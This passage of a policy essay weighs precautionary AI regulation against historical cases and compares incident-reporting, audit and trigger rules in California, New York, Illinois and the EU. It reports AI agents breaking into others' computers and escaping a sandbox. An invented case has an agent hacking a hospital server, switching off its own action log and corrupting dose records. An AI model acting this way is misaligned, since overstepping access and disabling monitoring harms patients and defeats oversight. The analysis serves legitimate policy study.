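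These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. METR, which developed the measure, put it at about seven months since 2019 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). At that rate, growth would be about 7-fold over 20 months and 35-fold over 36 months. Nobody can yet check the larger figures directly, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. No trend like this can continue indefinitely, since doubling every four months would mean an absurd 105 doublings in the 35 years that Congress took to regulate steam boilers.

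More importantly, task length does not measure danger. A model that can work unaided for a week could spend that time on something harmless, such as writing tax software. The harm it can do also depends on what it has access to, its safeguards and what people ask it to do, and none of these doubles every four months. The arithmetic shows how quickly a rule based on current abilities would go out of date, but not that the risk would be 512 times as large in 36 months.

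The delay before the offal ban did harm because people went on eating infected animals. The infectious agent itself did not change between 1986 and 1989, so a ban drafted in 1987 would have fitted the hazard just as well ten years later. An AI rule might not, because the systems may have changed. However, a regulator would find out much sooner whether an AI measure was working. The feed ban's effect on the number of sick cattle took years to appear, but a company can repeat a test on a model overnight. It can also withdraw a model from its own computers within hours, although it can't withdraw copies that it has let other people download.

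Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of arithmetic measures the wrong thing. They argue that a technology affects society when people use it, and that adoption takes decades. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before factories became much more productive, because owners had to redesign their buildings first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals and other risky settings adopt new tools even more slowly, sometimes with good reason. One system for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

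Narayanan and Kapoor say that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from using it, not from developing it. This is a strong argument about jobs and economic growth, but it is much weaker for the incidents of 2026, which happened while companies were testing and training their models. At OpenAI, the harm came before customers had the research model.

### The case against alarming analogies

People who want stricter rules tend to choose precedents that ended badly. In PoliticsHome's *We are ignoring all the warnings about AI*, Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, writes that "we know how the story ends", but she cites three cases that she picked for their bad endings: the financial crash of 2008, the 737 MAX and the harm children suffer online.

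Someone on the other side can draw up an opposite list just as easily. The Brookings Institution's *History's message about regulating AI* cites a vicar who expected printing to destroy the faith, an Ohio school board that called the railway a device of Satan, and clergy who blamed the telegraph on the devil. These examples are at least as selective. The essay's main advice is to regulate a technology's effects on people rather than the technology itself. That suits something as varied as AI quite well, but steamboats are a clear counterexample, since the law that worked set standards for boiler pressure and iron quality. The essay also claimed that research into human-like AI was advancing more slowly than people feared, which now looks wrong.

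In *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, Jamison (2026) questions whether regulators can see far enough ahead, and thinks policymakers are always tempted to "fight the last war". His example is from 1956, the year researchers at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name. That year the American government restricted two companies whose scientists were helping to create the field. AT&T had to license its patents widely and stay out of other businesses, and IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease. Officials were worried about telephones and punched cards and did not foresee that computing and communications would merge.

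The warning is fair, and it applies to anyone who would regulate AI the way governments regulate beef. But the 1956 cases were about monopoly, not safety. Jamison also admits that nobody can know whether the restrictions slowed AI down, because "history does not provide control groups". He is right, but this leaves his own title with little support. Officials who could not foresee the computer industry might also fail to foresee its dangers, so their limited foresight is no reason to expect things to go well.

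Narayanan and Kapoor object to both the alarm about AI and the proposed remedies. They call the risk of an AI pursuing its own aims to catastrophe "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more research would not remove the uncertainty. By that definition, the danger of BSE to people was speculative in 1988, since it might have been zero and experiments could have helped to settle the question. The danger turned out to be real. Calling a risk speculative therefore does not justify doing nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not use the term that way. Like MAFF's critics, they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major aim.

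In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor give historical examples of their own. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, because it feared the software would help criminals. Courts and later administrations lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, a senator proposed making it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet, and Congress eventually passed a much narrower law. These are good examples of a government overreacting to a general-purpose technology, and "Late lessons" would have been more balanced with a chapter on encryption. But these examples are selective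 too. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, at least for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents mostly disagree with them about the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which predictions about what it cannot do would be worthless. If that happens, lessons from boilers and BSE will not be much use either. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about jobs in 2035, but says that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion no longer hold, or soon won't.

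In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball finds it odd that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, set off a political panic when philosophers and scientists had been saying the same things for years. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its products as the work of geniuses and therefore as uniquely dangerous. His main objection is to "the framing", and he thinks that arguing over whether the chance of extinction is above 10% already concedes too much.

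Ball notes that AI's developers warn about the dangers of their own work, which sets AI apart from nearly every other case in the table. Boeing, Grünenthal and the beef industry all insisted that their products were safe. Of the older cases, only recombinant DNA began with a warning from the people doing the work, and that danger turned out to be small. Companies may also gain from frightening people. The Straits Times reports suspicions that AI executives want rules that would preserve their lead, head off harsher rules or give them an excuse to spend less. American meatpackers had similar reasons for accepting inspection in 1906.

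But Ball's argument works best against predictions of extinction, for which the public has little evidence beyond what insiders say. It is very weak against reports of the break-ins. Hugging Face announced the attack before it knew who was responsible, so the industry's tendency to dramatize cannot explain the announcement.

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned in the Guardian in February 2026 that the rush to sell AI could lead to a disaster like that of the *Hindenburg*. The German airship burned in 1937, killing 36 people and ending passenger airship travel. Wooldridge was concerned for the technology as well as for its victims, since one spectacular failure could destroy public confidence in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with most alarming comparisons, make a similar point about nuclear power, which a public backlash held back in many countries.

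The *Hindenburg* may be a poor guide to how a disaster would affect AI. Travellers gave up airships partly because aeroplanes were about to replace them. People kept eating beef after 1996, and airlines still fly the 737 MAX after two crashes that killed almost ten times as many people as the *Hindenburg* did. If customers would switch to another company's model after an AI disaster, fear of a disaster like the *Hindenburg* gives each company less reason to be careful than Wooldridge hopes.

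## What early-warning and precautionary rules for AI would contain

If fear of a disaster does not make AI companies careful enough, governments need rules that take effect before one happens. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed some of these rules, and the companies had promised to follow some others. People disagree mainly about how much evidence a government should have before it acts.

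### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 governments had backed. The report describes an "evidence dilemma". AI models sometimes improve suddenly, so officials may have to decide before much evidence exists. An early measure may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if officials wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before they are ready. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, with more emphasis on the speed of the technology. To ease it, the report mentions early-warning systems that trigger particular measures when new evidence appears, and rules that make developers show evidence of safety before release.

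California's argument over the dilemma began with Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in 2024. He then convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) argued largely from history. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had researched the harm their products did, and the public learned of that research far too late. The group concluded that AI companies should disclose more of what they know and let outsiders check it. It drew a different lesson from the early internet, whose designers gave little thought to security and made choices that later engineers found very hard to undo.

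The group also held that governments need not wait for harm to happen, because tests, simulations and past cases are evidence too. For example, physicists could predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage before one had exploded. But they had a good theory of fission, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a more capable AI model will do, so harm from AI is harder to predict.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against demanding a lot of evidence before any regulation. They value evidence, but think the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to publish, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. They also point out that tobacco firms in the 1960s and oil firms in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They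 want the first AI rules to produce information, and list 15 goals for such rules, including outside access to models and protection for whistleblowers.

The point about lopsided evidence is strong, and BSE supports it, since MAFF lacked evidence partly because it never paid for a survey of cattle in abattoirs. The point about motives is weaker, because many people who ask for evidence simply want to know. Even with better information, regulators may not know what to do if it is ambiguous, as it was when cats caught BSE in 1990. But the California group and Casper's team agree on starting with better information, and incident reports are an inexpensive way to get it.

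### Detecting incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computer operations. It puts extra duties on "large" developers, with revenue above $500 million a year. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) observes that all three use the same template. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

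- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to a death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The laws define this as a single incident, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model, that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
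- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments need these reports to step in before an incident becomes a catastrophe. Yet three of the four definitions apply only after serious harm. The Davis-Besse incident of 1977 injured nobody, so a nuclear law with this wording would not have required anyone to report it. On a plain reading, the three states' laws would not cover OpenAI's Medicare breach or the Gemini break-ins either. The attack on Hugging Face might count as deception, but OpenAI could argue that escaping a sandbox is not deceiving the people who built it.

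The European Union's AI Act defines serious incidents to include serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice sets the deadlines for reporting incidents, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
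| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the 15 days California allows to report an incident considerably longer than the other states' window. The states also differ in when that period starts, which may matter more. In California it starts when the developer discovers an incident, while in New York and Illinois it starts when the developer learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. A company that never reads its own alerts could claim in California that it had discovered nothing, but it would find it harder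 to defend a late report in New York if an alert had already given its staff the facts.

The states keep the reports secret, which is reasonable because they may describe unfixed security flaws. California may share them with its legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government, and it must publish an anonymous summary each year. Its law does not provide for warning other AI developers, although warning other nuclear plants was the most important step after Davis-Besse. An agency could send rival companies a technical alert within days without naming the company involved. New York's new office may add reporting and publication requirements, so it could perhaps arrange such alerts without a new law.

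Reports also depend on staff who are willing to speak. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief directors every quarter.

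But covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents leaving each other messages might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of lawbreaking. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists similar protections in Illinois. New York's Act contains no whistleblower protections. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act.

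The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large ones, so a small developer that hides an incident faces no fine under these laws.

### Independent assessment

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more models than most governments have, but only with the companies' consent. The EU's code, which Meta refused to sign, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have outside evaluators test their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

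The US federal government relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

Earlier that month Dario Amodei had proposed giving embedded evaluators access to a company's models and staff. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. OpenAI's November pilot with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups partly implements the proposal. Embedded evaluators could see training runs and internal tests, where the incidents of 2026 happened. An auditor who examines a finished model would miss both. But the evaluators could become like Boeing's representatives, who saw the problems and told only colleagues. To avoid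 that, someone other than the company should employ them, and they should be required to report serious findings to a public body.

Illinois has the strictest audit law. From 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents, though it may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

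These are better terms than the boiler inspectors of 1838 had, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who might soften a report to keep a client. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including its duty to follow its own published safety framework, but not whether the model is safe, so a company with a poor framework could pass every year.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law left them out. In 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills intended to build that industry. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. CIO Dive reports that the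 other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards of independence and integrity.

*California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reprinted by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, shows why it is hard for AI verifiers to be independent. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the new verifiers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This does not discredit the findings, which embarrassed OpenAI. But an evaluator without $400,000 can examine only companies that agree to pay, so a public fund for such work would probably do more to make evaluators independent than a registry would.

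### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a rule that if a model can do a certain thing, its developer must take a certain step before going further. Setting a trigger means deciding in advance what new fact would change the plan, which nobody did for the swine flu vaccine.

Current laws use a cruder trigger, the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, and the total does not depend on how the model behaves in a test. But it does not measure how dangerous a model is, and as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one that was above it. The California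 Legislature concedes in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk.

The laws let companies set their own capability thresholds, which are closer to the actual danger. Under SB 53 a large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds, how it tests for them and what safeguards it applies. The EU's code is more demanding. Signatories must describe measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and say what they will do at each.

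A Californian company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for what the framework must promise. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer a vague promise, such as "we will take appropriate steps", over a specific one, such as "we will stop training if the model scores above 60% on this test", because the specific promise is easier to break and a breach is easier to prove.

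Companies can also withdraw promises. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor and Transformer reported in February 2026 that a new version dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a fair argument for this change, since a careful company that stops alone may only help a careless one overtake it. But a promise with that condition lapses when competition is closest, which is probably when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. SB 53 would allow such a change as long as the company published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

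Anthropic paused some training and testing that summer, so companies sometimes stop without a pledge. But Anthropic paused only after agents had broken into other people's computers, and a trigger is meant to work earlier than that. A trigger would also be fairer if it bound every company at once.

### From staged release to pre-market approval

A warning is seldom reliable enough to justify the strongest response. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 model versions are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It will flag 18 dangerous versions and 49 safe ones, so only 27% of the flagged versions are dangerous. That is too few to justify scrapping every flagged version, but enough to justify holding each one back for a few weeks of further tests. If a second test with the same error rates also flags a version, and the two tests' mistakes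 are unrelated, the chance that the version is dangerous rises to about 87%. The first test will still have missed two dangerous versions, and it could miss more if models can recognise when they are being tested.

The mildest response is a staged release. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The United States restricts thalidomide in a similar way today.

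A pause is a stronger measure, but the companies have paused by choice, and none of the three state laws lets an official order one. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that SB 1047 would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing before launch, and that SB 53 requires neither. By contrast, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market, and to fine it for refusing.

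Pre-market approval is the strongest response. In testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, Altman suggested an agency to license the most capable models. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before release. Congress has not passed it. New York will bar large developers from operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

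The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) presents medicines, food, aviation and nuclear power as useful examples for AI regulation, but accepts that there is "no perfect analogue". Approval worked in the case of thalidomide because Frances Kelsey could refuse a drug whose maker had not answered her questions. It would be harder to apply to AI because companies keep changing their models. The state laws require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own framework when a change is large enough, whereas drug companies don't get to decide when a changed pill is a new drug.

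Approval before sale would also have missed most of the incidents of 2026, because they happened during training and testing. A checkpoint before a company gives a new model access to tools or the internet would have been better timed. The states only require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by about 70% between summaries.

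### Review dates

SB 53 is meant to avoid the long wait for revised rules that followed Asilomar. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and must cover the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This corrects a fault in SB 1047, under which no agency could have lowered the cost threshold. But the legislature still has to pass any change. The European Commission can adjust the EU's computing threshold itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member states. That arrangement suits a fast-moving technology better.

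None of these reviews would automatically lift a rule that had proved unnecessary. The closest provision lets companies follow federal rules instead, if the state accepts them as at least equivalent to its own. Wilson Sonsini explains that in California and New York this provision covers only incident reports, while in Illinois the federal standard must also match the state's requirements for risk assessments and audits.

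The strongest measures need an end date more than reporting rules do. For example, a law could let an agency order a 30-day pause and require it to publish new evidence before extending the pause. If the agency had no new evidence, the pause would end without anyone having to admit a mistake. But a company could withhold information until the time ran out, as drug companies could before 1962, when a drug counted as approved if the FDA did not respond. The time limit should therefore run only while the company is answering the agency's questions.

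### An invented incident

In a hypothetical case, a large developer sells a model in the EU and in all three states and also uses it internally for research. On 1 March 2027 one of its agents needs data on drug doses, and a hospital in Illinois refuses it access. The agent finds a flaw, gets into the hospital's server and switches off the tool that records its actions. It also accidentally changes some medication records, so a patient receives the wrong dose and falls seriously ill.

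On 3 March a monitoring tool raises an alert, but the on-call engineer takes it for a duplicate and closes it. On 22 March another engineer reads the records and works out what happened. Some of the hospital's records may still be wrong.

| Date | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Tell a suitable public safety or law enforcement authority, because patients may be in imminent danger |
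| 25 March | Report to New York and Illinois |
| 27 March | Report to the EU's AI Office, if this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code |
| 6 April | Report to California |
| 1 January 2028 | Nothing. California and New York owe their annual summaries, which may include the incident without naming the developer |
| 1 January 2029 | Nothing. Illinois owes its first summary |

The 24-hour rule helps most here, because the authority can warn the hospital. None of these AI laws requires the developer to warn the hospital directly, though other laws might. The longest delay, from 3 to 22 March, comes before anyone at the company understands the alert. New York could argue that the alert already contained enough information for a reasonable belief, and that the deadline therefore passed on 6 March. A few rulings accepting that argument would give companies a strong reason to read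 their alerts promptly.

Now suppose that a nurse notices the wrong dose and the patient never takes it. Three of the four American definitions no longer apply. The fourth covers deception, but the company can argue that the agent switched off a recording tool without deceiving anybody, or that the incident did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. It might lawfully tell none of the states. The European deadline for cybersecurity breaches might still apply, although the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the EU's duty covers as much as people hope. The agent has the same fault in both versions, and other companies could learn the same things from it.

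A fuller system would have acted on the alert itself. It could stop a run automatically when a recording tool is switched off, so the agent would have lost its access within minutes. An embedded evaluator would have seen the alert and reported it, and the agency would have warned other developers the same week. If the company could not show that it had fixed the problem, it would have to stop giving that model internet access for 30 days. This would be a nuisance if the alert proved false, but the company could still sell the model for other purposes.

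### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including inaction. Delaying a new drug can lead to deaths, for example, and so can approving it. In his view, the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They fear vivid dangers more than likely ones and mind losing what they have more than missing a benefit.

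Guarding against one risk can mean neglecting others. When Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima, officials guarded against another meltdown and gave less thought to people in cold homes. The same objection applies to AI, since a rule that holds back a dangerous model may also hold back a tool for finding new medicines or repairing security flaws. But the objection has much less force against a weak version of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's. It also hardly applies to a duty to report incidents, because reporting doesn't stop anyone from doing anything.

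Sunstein kept a narrower form of precaution, the "anti-catastrophe principle", for cases in which some outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can estimate their probability. Under it, regulators should prefer the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. They should also consider what the precaution would cost and whether it could lead to a catastrophe of its own.

Suppose a government is deciding about a new model and scores each result in arbitrary units of benefit:

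| Option | If the model is dangerous | If it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release it now | −1,000 | +10 |
| Delay it for three months of tests | −50 | +8 |
| Never release it | 0 | 0 |

Pure maximin rules out ever releasing the model, because the worst result of every other option is below zero. It would rule out release even if a safe model were worth 10,000 units, which is why Sunstein adds the condition about cost. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, an immediate release is worth 10 − 1,010*p* on average and a delay is worth 8 − 58*p*. The delay is better than an immediate release when *p* is above 0.2%, and better than a permanent ban when *p* is below 14%.

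So a government can choose the delay without knowing whether the chance of danger is 1% or 10%. Like the break-even rule for BSE, this conclusion holds only if little is lost by delaying and the tests are useful. It would fail if three months of tests found nothing, or if a less careful rival released a similar model in the meantime. Competition from rivals is where AI differs most from Sunstein's simpler cases. A country that worries about an enemy's AI may believe that either releasing or delaying its own could lead to catastrophe, and his principle then gives it very little help.

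### Innovation and capture

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that "the future needs protection from the law". He sees people repeatedly marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, and agencies' rules go out of date because they are so laborious to change. He would rely on existing general law, such as contract, criminal law and the right to sue for harm, which judges adapt one case at a time.

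The drug lag and the red flag law show that safety rules can slow innovation. The usual reply is that they help it, because people will not use what they do not trust. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls regulation "an enabler of innovation" for this reason. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia whom Dickinson cites as an opponent, argues that the choice between digital regulation and innovation is a false one. She attributes Europe's weakness in technology less to regulation than to its fragmented market, scarce investment capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent.

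Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, says in the Daily Herald that government responded to cars, electricity and air travel "by building safeguards" rather than banning them or leaving them alone. This is broadly true, but it does not show that any particular safeguard was worthwhile. The better reply to Dickinson is that the laws passed so far place little burden on companies. None of the three states makes a company wait for permission to release a model. Dickinson's objection would be much stronger against an approval system with slow and understaffed reviewers.

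His alternative, lawsuits, also has a poor record in the cases that matter here. Few victims of steamboat explosions sued, partly because many owners could not have paid. Victims also need to know what caused the harm before they can sue, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models got into had noticed nothing. Courts can still help a good deal, and they would be more effective if companies had to keep and report the evidence.

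Dickinson's other main objection is capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. He cites the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that the regulation works mainly for their benefit. Big companies have a lot at stake and can afford lobbyists, while each member of the public has little at stake. Big companies can also bear the cost of compliance more easily than new competitors can, as the big American meatpackers knew in 1906.

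The state laws are unlikely to keep new companies out of the market, at least until those companies grow, because the heaviest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature says in SB 53 that it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York charges only large developers for the running costs of its new office.

Regulators can also be captured because they depend on the companies they regulate, and a revenue threshold does not prevent this. The companies write the thresholds, choose the auditors and supply the computing power for investigations. California even lets a large developer replace the three-monthly schedule for risk summaries with another "reasonable schedule" of its own. New York copied this clause but requires its office to agree to the schedule. Small changes like this, which give officials a say in company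 decisions, are a more practical answer to capture than having no rules, because without rules companies would set their own.
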